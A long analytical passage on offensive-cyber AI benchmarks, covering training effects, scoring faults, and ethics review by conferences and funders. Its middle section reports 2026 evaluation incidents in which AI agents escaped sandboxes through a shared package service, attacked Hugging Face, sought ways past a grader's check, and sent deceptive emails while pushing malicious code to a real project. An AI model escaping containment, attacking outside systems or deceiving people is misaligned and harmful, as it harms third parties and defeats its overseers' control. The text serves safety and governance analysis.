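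Explanations of a flaw can help as well. CyberGym offers optional hints, the fullest of which include a record of the crash and the code that fixes the flaw. With these, GPT-5.5 solved 60.0% of Du and colleagues' 200 test tasks in one attempt, compared with 23.5% without them. But without hints it solved 63.0% in eight separate attempts, and 77.0% when it could learn from its earlier failures. More attempts can therefore make up for missing hints. Weaker models may also be less able to use the hints. GPT-5.4 mini improved from 23.5% to only 32.0% with the full hints, but reached 39.5% with a plan that another model had written from them.

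The written solutions in the CTF-Dojo experiment had a similar effect, raising the average number of puzzles solved across six models from 168 to 217 out of 658. Only 150 of the puzzles had a matching solution, so if the solutions made no difference on the rest, they enabled the models to solve an average of 49 more of those 150, or about a third. Contestants had already published these solutions, so a benchmark that only collected them would save an attacker some searching but reveal nothing new.

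### Leaderboards and rising scores

Developers of the leading models know whether they train for offensive cyber skill, but outsiders cannot tell from the benchmark scores. Yang and colleagues complain that even the companies behind the strongest open-weight models, which anyone can download, do not provide a reproducible method for training this skill.

Academic groups openly use the benchmarks as targets. Yang and colleagues compared several ways of handling a model's working memory when it fills up during a long task. Cutting off old text gave 45.6% on CyberGym, while summarising it gave 54.5% to 58.1%, depending on the timing. The best of these settings produced their headline score. Scoring the methods on a public benchmark therefore helped them build a better agent for triggering flaws. Without CyberGym they could have used another benchmark, though perhaps a less convenient one.

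A rising score cannot show that the benchmark caused the rise, because models also get better at reading code, using tools and keeping track of long tasks. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 23 kinds of cybersecurity question. A single underlying factor accounted for 95.25% of the variation in scores, so models that did well on one kind of question mostly did well on the others. The test used written questions rather than attack tasks, and including both small and very large models would exaggerate the pattern. Still, a newer model could easily score higher on an offensive benchmark that its developer had never looked at.

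Training in software engineering does not always carry over to hacking. In *Cyber-Zero*, a 32-billion-parameter model trained for software engineering solved 12.7% of the security puzzles, while a general model of the same size and family solved 23.2%. The software-engineering model had specialised too narrowly, however, so its result is weak evidence about the broad training that leading developers use.

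A fairer test would compare published tasks with similar ones that the builder had kept secret. Let *P* be the average score of new models on the published tasks and *H* their score on the hidden ones, measured at the time of release (0) and a year later (1). The estimated effect of publication would be:

(*P*₁ − *P*₀) − (*H*₁ − *H*₀)

If the public score rose from 20% to 60% and the hidden score from 20% to 50%, the estimate would be 10 points. That would be too high if models had memorised the published answers without becoming more skilful, and too low if training on the published tasks had also improved the hidden score, as the experiments above suggest it might. The builder would also need plenty of hidden tasks. The *3CB* benchmark kept back four challenges, so one extra success would raise a model's hidden score by 25 points.

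### Whether higher scores mean more danger

Even if a benchmark makes models better at its tasks, attackers may have little use for the improvement. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that a risk assessment should also consider how often attackers would use a capability and how much harm would follow. They expect attackers to adopt AI if it cuts their costs, lets them reach more victims, reduces the expertise they need or helps them avoid detection.

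Their main example is phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. ChatGPT made fluent messages easy to write from late 2022, but the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023. An industry group's count fell sharply that year after a provider of free web addresses closed. Criminals had apparently been limited by a shortage of cheap web addresses, not by their writing. A benchmark might likewise do little damage if it improves a skill attackers already have plenty of.

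Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote in early 2025, when models were much weaker, so their evidence about what attackers do is out of date. Their distinction between capability and risk still holds, but it does not always make a benchmark look less worrying. They also note that a benchmark tests a model in one harness, and an attacker may build a better one. A low score could therefore understate what an attacker could do with the model.

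Scores can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to skill. Berriche and colleagues audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks containing 48,662 questions and found 15 recurring faults. In one benchmark, the software cut off each model's output at the first line break. Qwen3.6 reasons before it answers, so the software recorded nothing for it. Correcting this raised Qwen3.6's score by 85.9 percentage points. When Berriche and colleagues standardised the testing procedure, nine of the ten models moved by at least three places in at least one benchmark's ranking. Some answer keys were also faulty. An automated check of 998 suspicious questions confirmed errors in 238.

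All eight benchmarks use written questions, which are less useful than executable tasks for training an attacker. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* cites a finding from CAIBench that knowing about security does not make a model able to attack or defend. A review scheme could probably exempt most question-and-answer tests without losing much.

Executable tests avoid some of these faults because a program either crashes or does not, but they have others. Du and colleagues found that three of their 200 tasks may be impossible, because CyberGym's own solutions to them fail its grader. More importantly, GPT-5.5 scored between 23.5% and 77.0% on the same tasks without hints or a planner, depending on how many attempts it had and whether it could learn from its mistakes. A before-and-after comparison therefore means little unless researchers hold these conditions fixed. Du and colleagues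 allowed at most eight attempts per task both with and without the trained planner. With the planner, GPT-5.5 solved 24 more tasks and used fewer attempts, 560 rather than 619.

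## Incidents during cyber evaluations in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents attacked real outside targets during at least two cyber evaluations, one at OpenAI and one at AISI. Both organisations were testing how dangerous a model was.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

Wang and colleagues built the *ExploitGym* tasks, but OpenAI ran them on its own computers and in its own configuration. It was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more persistent research model that it never intended to release. OpenAI switched off the filters that block dangerous cyber requests in its public products. Each agent worked in a separate sandbox with no direct internet connection, but all the agents could install software from a shared internal package service. OpenAI explained in a technical report in August that the agents escaped through this service.

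OpenAI invited two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the package service to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had administrator-level access to several of its computer clusters within 13 hours of first running code there. They also copied four private code repositories. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face found they had accessed five customer datasets.

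OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop this, as its own chronology shows.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left one another notes on the package service during training, then used it to reach the internet | An internal team saw some of this activity |
| 26 to 27 June | Took administrator control of the service and scanned the internal network | Staff traced an alert to *ExploitGym* but advised that the run need not stop |
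| 4 to 7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Rebuilt it, blocked the known weaknesses and resumed cyber tests |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again | Did not notice |
| 11 to 13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Asked Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, whether its own data was safe |
| 19 to 20 July | Took control of parts of OpenAI's research systems | Blocked *ExploitGym* and connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack |

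Hugging Face had by then detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, as KQED reported.

OpenAI's description of the test environment does not mention anyone reviewing the plan before the run. A reviewer could have asked why supposedly isolated agents shared a service, but could not have listed undiscovered flaws. A rule about when to stop, like the one in the July 2026 biology policy, would probably have helped more than a review. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff made the decision about stopping, and the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the agents' messages.

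### Unsolvable tasks and a check that was switched off

Most of the problems began with tasks the agents could not solve. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one, since (93 ÷ 198) ÷ (7 ÷ 700) ≈ 47. Some of the 198 may be very hard rather than impossible. Agents also became more likely to join the message board the longer they worked, so impossible tasks may not explain the whole difference.

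The builders included impossible tasks unintentionally, because it can be difficult to tell whether a flaw is exploitable and some tasks lack a reference exploit that would settle it. A builder could publish a list of the tasks that have working exploits, to show that they are solvable, and keep the exploits themselves private to avoid helping attackers.

The investigators disagree about what the agents were looking for. Hugging Face and OpenAI say the agents were trying to get the test answers. METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, since many had already decided that their tasks were impossible. Within hours, the agents had found a way to generate valid flags without attacking the target. But they had read in the *ExploitGym* paper that a second check would reject flags obtained this way, so they looked for a way to get past that check, which OpenAI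 had not switched on.

Whatever their motive, the agents downloaded private files belonging to CyberGym, a benchmark of known software flaws, and placed an encrypted copy of one archive in a public dataset. Anyone considering gated release should therefore ask how secure the storage site is.

METR's account is more independent than OpenAI's, but OpenAI still set limits on it. METR's three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and addressed seven agreed questions, which did not include whether the safeguards or the planned fixes were adequate. They took no payment apart from about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

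### New rules and a lawsuit

On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model. It then tightened network access, required stronger sandboxes for high-risk work, and expanded the automatic monitoring of agents' written reasoning. The monitoring system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. If staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they should pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved its detection after studying this incident.

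Despite the first round of changes, another research model gained limited internet access in September, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published on 23 October, describes moving this work to offline environments and using the company's strongest models to attack the boundaries. Those models still found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet.

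Under the rules in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, frontier training has no live internet access, and staff can halt a job's output within 35 seconds. A model must also pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff and another before public release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes going further by requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. These commitments are substantial, but they bind only OpenAI, so a university group that downloads *ExploitGym* has no such obligations.

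California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public, and wants a judge to order changes and make it give up profits from the practices at issue (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Xinhua reported that the complaint also alleges OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but disclosed only 27 publicly. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

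The court has yet to test these allegations. The defendants are two OpenAI entities, not *ExploitGym*'s builders, which is reasonable given where the main failures occurred. A lawsuit may make other companies more careful, but it can begin only after something has gone wrong. If the figure of 80 is accurate, voluntary disclosure would probably give a reviewer a poor idea of how often tests go wrong.

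### AISI's test on the open internet

AISI deliberately gave its agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters to see what they could do, according to its *Incident Report*. It did not tell them to avoid the internet, Axios reported in *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems.

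The agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, according to eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. The Record reported that the agent also invented online identities and sent deceptive emails to real developers. A developer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

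AISI designed and ran this test itself, and made two mistakes in the design. According to Cyber Daily, staff misconfigured some tasks, leaving them with no apparent solution, and AISI thinks this pushed the models towards more extreme methods. AISI also thought it did not need to tell models with alignment training (training in acceptable behaviour) to avoid deceiving real people. It is unclear whether anyone outside the team reviewed the plan beforehand. AISI is a specialist government body with no model to sell, so expertise and freedom from commercial pressure are evidently not enough to prevent this kind of accident.

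In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published on 23 October, AISI replayed the scenario to find out why Mythos 5 had behaved this way. The model attacked no less often when told that the target was a real, unrelated person, although it often said such an attack would be harmful when asked separately. Newer Claude models attacked less but said more often that they were being tested, so they might not show the same restraint in situations they take to be real. In an assessment that month, Anthropic called Mythos 5's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

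OpenAI had more success with instructions. In preliminary experiments after the July incident, using the instructions and agent software from its public products reduced attacks on out-of-scope systems during *ExploitGym* tests by a factor of more than 100. The two results are compatible, because a model may follow an explicit rule to stay within bounds but ignore a fact about its target. OpenAI also changed the agent software, so the instructions may not account for the whole reduction. A reviewer would be unwise to accept either as a replacement for containment.

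AISI said it would add real-time monitoring and more precise network controls to future tests. It also searched about 40,000 past transcripts for similar behaviour it might have missed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

Anthropic also had accidents in one set of its own cyber evaluations. It told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the real internet. METR is investigating the accidents under an initial eight-week agreement that covers transcripts from outside the period when they happened and allows employees to share confidential information. METR had narrower access at OpenAI, where the company fixed the dates and most questions about wider patterns were out of scope.

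### Running a test and publishing one

These incidents were laboratory accidents, closer to failures of biosafety than of biosecurity, which concerns deliberate misuse. Nobody had downloaded a benchmark to train an agent for criminal use. Even if a review committee had blocked publication of *ExploitGym*, OpenAI could have had the same accident with a private set of tasks. If the committee had approved publication, the tests would still have done no outside damage had OpenAI's containment held. The incidents are therefore a good argument for reviewing how an organisation runs a test, including what its agents can reach and who is responsible for stopping them.

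These incidents are weak evidence about whether to release a dataset. That decision depends on how much a stranger would gain from the tasks, which the training experiments measure much more directly. The attack on Hugging Face shows what capable agents can do with few safeguards, so it makes any given improvement in their skill more worrying. But a reviewer cannot use it to estimate how much of that improvement would come from publishing another benchmark.

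Publication affects the risk of accidents in one way, by letting more people run the test, most of whom will have fewer security staff than OpenAI. Benchmark builders can help by identifying tasks that nobody has solved and describing the containment a run needs, though they can't control who follows the advice.

### The December result

Despite these accidents, testing provides information about what models can do. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that OpenAI's two Astra models broke into the range in every completed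 run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reported that AISI had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer".

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The conditions favoured GPT-6.2 Astra because AISI had disabled the model's cyber safeguards, the network had no security team to respond, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Even under those conditions, 12 successes in 12 runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as 78% on this network, and they are weaker evidence about other networks.

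In AISI's view, the result supports OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber risk. OpenAI says a model can reach that threshold by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". A test on one simulated company network cannot show all of that, but the models did original security research to get through a defended network with no planted route, which is much closer to the definition than solving a puzzle with a known answer. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated one level lower, failed on the same network, so the test also distinguished between the two rating levels.

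The result was also useful outside OpenAI. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that the National Cyber Security Centre responded by saying organisations must reassess their resilience now. If AISI had needed to wait 90 days for approval, the time the American biology board has to give its advice, that warning might not have come until March 2027. But AISI could not safely rely on an old approval, because a model that can break into a hardened network may also get out of a sandbox that held GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone has to check the containment again for each much stronger model.

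## How computing venues, benchmark builders and funders review such work now

Most benchmark builders decide for themselves what is safe to release and explain the decision in a short statement near the end of their paper. Conference reviewers may challenge that statement, but by then the experiments are over and the tasks may already be online. Some funders ask about misuse before they pay out the money.

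### What builders hold back

Two biology benchmarks are a useful comparison because their builders work in a field used to these questions. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on three laboratory-related tasks. One of these, Screening Evasion, asks the agent to disguise a DNA order so that suppliers' checks miss it. Liu and colleagues omitted that task's prompt from the paper. They judged that the benefits of publishing the rest outweighed the risks, partly because the tasks "test capabilities already documented in public literature". Yet they also report that Screening Evasion has no published protocol, and that this may be why models did worst on it. Perhaps they meant that other papers describe the general idea but not a complete method. An outside reviewer would probably have asked them to clarify this.

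Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) were much more cautious with *BioSecBench-Refusal*, which tests whether agents refuse dangerous requests. The benchmark has 46 fictional tasks that conceal a hazard and 61 legitimate ones adapted from published research. The team made two examples public and restricted access to the full set, an approach it describes as consistent with accepted practice in biosecurity. Experts on the project reviewed one another's tasks, but they were checking for technical accuracy and fit with the benchmark.

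Builders of cyber benchmarks tend to release more. *KaliBench* (2026) tests whether models can write correct commands for the tools in Kali Linux, an operating system for security testing. *MobileCybench* (2026) has agents look for flaws in 13 open-source mobile apps. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) uses flaws that were not yet public. The table also includes *CyberGym* (2025), which other groups have since used to train models, and two benchmarks from earlier sections.

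| Benchmark or study | What the builders withheld | Main reason they gave |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, CyberGym-E2E | Nothing mentioned | Developers had already disclosed and repaired every flaw |
| *CyberGym* | Some triggering inputs, until a repair is out or 90 days have passed | No immediate risk to software users |
| *KaliBench* | Nothing mentioned | No new threats introduced directly |
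| *MobileCybench* | Agents' exploits and logs, and most of the newly found flaws | These would give an attacker a working exploit |
| *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* | Private targets, exploit instructions, repairs and full records of attempts | Less misuse and premature disclosure |
| Saebo and colleagues, CyberDualEval | No tasks mentioned, but the terms allow only lawful, authorised safety research | Misuse is possible but unlikely |
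| Liu and colleagues, ABC-Bench | The prompt for one of three tasks | Benefits of safety testing outweigh the risks |
| Wintermute and colleagues, BioSecBench-Refusal | 105 of 107 tasks | Accepted practice in biosecurity |

In all eight cases the builders judged the risk themselves, and none of their statements mentions an outside reviewer. These hand-picked examples can't show what is typical. Oddly, a team testing whether models refuse requests has restricted access to nearly all its tasks, while Shi and colleagues put a dataset with triggering inputs for 920 software flaws on a public website. This is partly because developers had repaired those flaws, and probably also because each team followed the custom of its own field.

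*MobileCybench* handled individual flaws carefully. The team found 23 previously unknown flaws while building the benchmark and reported them all to the apps' developers. They released only the five that were already public and had working tasks, and promised to add the others as fixes came out. In deciding whether to release a benchmark for offensive agents at all, the paper says the team weighed the question as two earlier benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, had done, and followed their choice. But those benchmarks were dealing with weaker models, so a decision that was sensible then could be wrong now, even if the tasks are no more dangerous.

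The statement in *KaliBench* addresses one route to harm but overlooks another. The benchmark's builders drew on public documentation, so they are probably right that attackers would learn little from the dataset that they couldn't look up. But they also designed a scoring rule that can reward a model for a correct command without running the command, trained their own models on the benchmark, and released separate training and test tasks. The experiments on CyberGym and similar benchmarks suggest that this kind of training deserves more attention than the documentation does.

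Restrictions on use also vary in strength. Saebo and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious user could practise on their environments or use them to find where a model's refusals stop. They rely on a licence and warnings against unauthorised use. These might deter a company or university with lawyers, but a criminal who had the files would ignore them. Wintermute and colleagues restrict access, which is a stronger protection if somebody checks who is asking and the files are stored securely.

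Model developers already vet some security researchers. Wang and colleagues ran *ExploitGym* under OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which let approved security researchers use models for work the companies normally block. Such programmes control who can use a model, but Wang's team still had to decide whether to publish the tasks.

### Disclosure rules and the skills they miss

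Security researchers have argued for decades about publication, mostly of individual flaws. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) describes the two traditional positions. Supporters of full disclosure publish a flaw openly to force the developer to act. Supporters of responsible disclosure tell the developer privately, allow time for a repair and publish later. The 90-day limit in *CyberGym* comes from the second tradition. If the developer does nothing for 90 days, the benchmark's builders may publish anyway, because otherwise a slow company could leave its customers unaware of the flaw indefinitely.

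This custom protects people who use the affected software. It does much less to limit the skill a model could gain from a benchmark, because a model can learn from a flaw that developers repaired years ago. Builders who say that all the flaws in their benchmark are old and repaired have answered the question security researchers usually ask, but a reviewer worried about training would need to ask what a model could learn from those flaws.

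Export law also covers intrusion software. Happe, Cito and Wachter cite a 2013 amendment to the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among governments on exports of weapons and sensitive technology, and a 2021 EU regulation, both of which treat such software as a controlled item. But the Wassenaar controls generally exempt software in the public domain, so a builder who posts a benchmark publicly would probably face less control than one who sends it privately to a single foreign partner.

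### An audit of papers on hacking agents

A statement that mentions misuse may not lead to any precautions. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) examined 54 papers that introduced AI agents for penetration testing, in which security staff attack a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. It excluded benchmarks, so its figures describe a related type of research.

| What the paper reports | Papers, out of 54 |
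|---|---|
| Protection for the experiment itself, such as a sandbox | 49 (91%) |
| The possibility of dual use or misuse | 31 (57%) |
| Public release of the agent's code | 21 (39%) |
| Bypassing a model's safety filters | 9 (17%) |
| A concrete measure against misuse | 8 (15%) |
| Withholding or gating code for security reasons | 4 (7%) |
| An explicit weighing of harms and benefits, with a decision | 4 (7%) |

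Most of the teams protected their laboratories, but few tried to protect anyone else. Only seven of the 31 papers that recognised dual use reported a concrete measure against misuse. None of the nine papers whose teams bypassed a model's safety filters mentioned telling the company that made the model.

Happe and Cito counted only what the papers reported, so some teams may have done more. Another 23 papers didn't say whether their code was available, and some of those teams may have kept it private out of caution. If all of them did, and Happe and Cito also count general defensive advice as a precaution, the total rises to 38 papers, leaving 16 with no measure.

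Teams that released their code or prompts were more likely to mention dual use than those that did not (70% against 44%). Publishing may have made them think about it, or they may have felt they had more to explain. Either way, a reviewer shouldn't treat a good discussion of the risks as a sign that the team has reduced them.

*ExploitBench* also puts most of its effort into containment. It runs the targets on a separate system and describes its goal as rigorous measurement, or science, even though it asks models to write exploits. That description is fair, and the containment should help prevent accidents, but neither affects what other people do with the benchmark.

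### The Linux-kernel study and the Menlo Report

American university ethics boards, called institutional review boards (IRBs), mainly protect people who take part in research, such as patients or survey respondents. University ethics boards were not designed to judge software releases, and a study at the University of Minnesota showed how much a focus on participants can leave out.

To test whether someone could slip a security flaw into the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, researchers sent its maintainers flawed changes disguised as helpful ones. They did not ask for the maintainers' consent. They had not thought of the study as human-subjects research and did not seek approval from their university's review board beforehand. The board later considered the study and also judged that it was not human-subjects research. The IEEE Symposium on Security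 and Privacy (IEEE S&P), a leading security conference, accepted the paper for 2021. Kernel developers then objected publicly to being used in an experiment, and the researchers withdrew the paper.

The board had answered a narrow question. The developers lost time and trust, and a mistake could have left a flaw in software that millions of people use, but neither problem fitted easily into a form about human participants. An offensive-cyber benchmark fits even less well, because it may involve no outside people. For example, *KaliBench* states that no individual consent was necessary because its dataset contains no personal information or human-subject data. That is correct, but it doesn't address whether the dataset could help an attacker.

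Computing has its own ethical framework, the Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012. It grew out of disputes over research on botnets, networks of computers that criminals have secretly taken over. The report sets out four principles. Respect for persons covers consent and people's rights. Beneficence means reducing harm and increasing benefits. Justice concerns who bears the risks and who benefits. Respect for law and public interest extends the researcher's duties to society. Happe and Cito treat this fourth principle as the main basis for considering dual use.

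The Menlo Report took about ten years to appear in the top security conferences' calls for papers. Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, read 99 calls from the four top conferences and interviewed 20 members of the field, half of them senior. IEEE S&P was the first to mention the report, in 2022. Interviewees found it hard to turn into practical decisions. It can guide a benchmark builder to weigh harm to strangers, but it has no scale for measuring how much harm a grader or an exploit might do.

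The Minnesota study had a more immediate effect. IEEE S&P and USENIX Security, another of the four, both created research ethics committees in 2022. Nine of the 20 interviewees mentioned the controversy when explaining why conferences took up ethics, though one senior researcher thought it had only sped up a change that was already under way. *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025) also links the case to the new committees, to workshops, and to review forms that let a reviewer flag a paper for closer examination.

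### How a conference committee handles a paper

The process usually starts when an ordinary reviewer flags a paper. One or two members of the ethics committee read it, send the authors questions through the submission system and make a recommendation. Only the conference chairs can reject the paper. They have sometimes accepted a controversial paper and printed a statement about its ethics on the first page.

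Committee review is more independent than a builder's own judgement. USENIX, for example, excludes reviewers who work at the same institution as an author, have recently collaborated with one, or belong to an organisation that funds one. The committees also know the subject. But they see only the papers that reviewers flag, and Hantke and colleagues report a concern that technically minded reviewers may miss ethical problems. One interviewee suggested that committees also check a random sample of unflagged papers, much as the new American biology board may audit negative attestations.

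Timing is a bigger weakness, because a committee can't undo an experiment it objects to. Three junior researchers wanted to consult a committee while planning their work, but at least four senior ones thought there was too little capacity. Two senior researchers recalled such a service, which had closed because few people used it. They suspected that the researchers who most needed advice didn't realise they had an ethical question. Builders of offensive benchmarks usually do realise they have one, so an early service might suit them better than it suited the field as a whole.

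Conferences can also reach different ethics decisions on the same paper. One interviewee had seen a paper rejected on ethical grounds at one of the four conferences and accepted at another. Participants liked the idea of a single committee for all four, rating it 4.0 out of 5 on average, and rated adding outside ethics experts 4.6. Hantke's team had told them to ignore practical difficulties, which probably raised both scores. USENIX brought in outside experts in 2025, when it paired philosophers with technical members of its committee, and two interviewees said this had worked well.

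Rejection may not keep a dangerous dataset out of circulation. Two interviewees dismissed the worry that authors would publish elsewhere, saying that papers outside the top conferences have little impact and do little for a career. That may be true of the credit a researcher gets, but an attacker can download a benchmark just as easily from a minor venue.

### What the USENIX figures count

In 2025 USENIX Security became the first of the four to require an ethics section in every paper. Hantke and colleagues report that more than 20% of submissions in its first cycle failed to meet the requirement, mainly because authors had left the section out. The conference's chairs report that 350 of 2,385 papers (14.7%) were rejected over both cycles for breaking submission rules of any kind. These rejections fell from 245 in the first cycle to 105 in the second, which suggests that authors learned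 the rules.

These figures show that a conference can enforce a requirement. They give almost no information about how often reviewers found research too dangerous to publish, since they would include a harmless paper rejected for omitting the section but not a dangerous paper accepted with a complete one.

The rule changed some researchers' behaviour. More than half of the interviewees said that writing an ethics section helped them reflect, and one said they had thought more about ethics than for any other conference. Others did the minimum. Two junior researchers reported copying text from other papers or having a language model write the section. One conference chair said that "almost anyone I've talked to hates" the requirement.

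USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2026) for its 2026 conference told authors to identify everyone their research might affect, including through future publication, and to explain which harms they had reduced and which remained. They also had to justify separately their decisions to do the research and to publish it. Authors attested that their work and their plans after publication were ethical. The conference could reject a paper without review if its ethics appendix was missing or inadequate.

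Several of USENIX's instructions apply closely to offensive benchmarks. IRB approval was not enough, because such boards may know little about computer security. Authors also could not rely on what a similar project had done, since technology changes and "what might have been ethical in the past may no longer be ethical". *MobileCybench* would have needed more justification than the precedent of Cybench and BountyBench. USENIX also reminded authors that the most ethical choice is sometimes not to do the research, or not to publish it.

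USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026), dated July and covering the 2027 conference, strongly encourages an ethics appendix but no longer requires one. Reviewers still assess ethics, can ask authors for more information and may reject a paper on ethical grounds. The organisers expect established types of research to need little analysis, which would leave more time for new or substantial risks. This seems a sensible way to reduce box-ticking, but offensive-cyber benchmarks could now be treated as established research and receive little analysis, even though the models they test, and might help to train, keep getting stronger.

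IEEE S&P required a titled ethics section for 2026. Happe and Cito compared its rules with those of five other security conferences and found that all six reserved the right to reject a paper on ethical grounds, but none required every author to discuss misuse. USENIX and ACM CCS asked for this discussion only in some cases or encouraged it, and Happe and Cito recorded no such provision for IEEE S&P.

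NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, relies on a checklist in which authors state whether they have discussed harmful uses of their work and described safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. Authors may answer "no" or "not applicable" with a short justification, and reviewers can send a paper for ethics review. Several security researchers whom Hantke's team interviewed wanted a similar checklist because it would give authors clearer instructions and prevent rejections over a missing heading. But it would also make it easier for benchmark builders to address misuse in a single sentence.

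### Pressure to release

The same conferences that ask about harm also push authors to publish their data, because other researchers need to run a benchmark to check it, and graders often contain mistakes that the builders missed. USENIX Security's *Ethics and open science policy* therefore requires authors to share datasets and code, and the conference may reject even an accepted paper if they don't.

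For 2026, USENIX said authors might have ethical reasons to keep exploits for unknown flaws private, but it still expected them to share everything else. In its 2027 call, USENIX accepts "adversarial risk" as a reason for withholding material and asks authors to show that material to reviewers in confidence where they can. This is useful for a dangerous benchmark because a few people outside the team can examine the exploits without making them public.

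Authors still have to justify withholding material more than releasing it. Under the 2027 rules, a builder must explain why any part of a benchmark will not be public, but need not write an ethics appendix to justify releasing the rest. The NeurIPS datasets and benchmarks track adds to the pressure to release, since it has required authors to give reviewers access to their data and code when they submit. A builder who is unsure about releasing a benchmark may well find it easier to publish it.

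Conferences do not control when a benchmark is released, either. USENIX allows authors to post their papers online during review. In the first cycle for 2027, authors had to submit by 25 August 2026 and were due a decision on 3 December. A builder who posted the paper and dataset in August would have given attackers access to the tasks for more than three months before the committee decided, and a rejection would not have removed copies already downloaded.

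### Review before the money arrives

A funder can raise questions before anyone builds a benchmark's tasks. Shi and colleagues report that the University of California's Noyce Initiative partly funded CyberGym-E2E. Liu and colleagues thank two philanthropic funders, Sentinel Bio and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, among others. Neither team mentions in its statement on risk any condition that a funder set on the release. The funders may have discussed the release privately, but readers can't tell from the papers.

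Stanford University has tested a more formal approach. Applicants to one of its main AI grant programmes describe the risks their project poses to society and what they will do about them. A panel from several disciplines, called the Ethics and Society Review, comments and sometimes asks for changes. Researchers can't receive the money until they complete the process. The review fills some of the gap left by IRBs because it considers effects on people who never take part in the research.

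The panel handled 41 proposals in its first year, giving advice while researchers could still use it. Dual use was among the problems it raised most often. In a survey, 58% of the researchers who responded said the process had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again. These answers are self-reported, and applicants have reasons to be polite about a panel whose review they must pass to get a grant. Still, their willingness to repeat the process is encouraging, given how much the USENIX requirement annoyed people.

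Stanford's panel can affect only projects that need its funding. It doesn't review benchmarks built by a company with its own budget or by a student without a grant. The review also happens before the tasks exist, so the panel can't examine the exploits or test the grader. Someone would have to review the finished benchmark before release.

The German Research Foundation, Germany's main public research funder, and the national academy Leopoldina encouraged institutions to create committees for security-relevant research in any discipline. The system does not depend on a single grant programme, and a computer scientist at a German university can take a benchmark to an existing committee. These committees rarely vote against a project outright, so a researcher can get help without expecting a ban.

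These committees receive few cases, which makes it harder for them to build expertise. A committee that considers one case in eight years, the average in Germany, would have little practice in judging exploits, and its next case might be about chemistry or facial recognition. It could bring in a security specialist, but it would first need to know which questions to ask.

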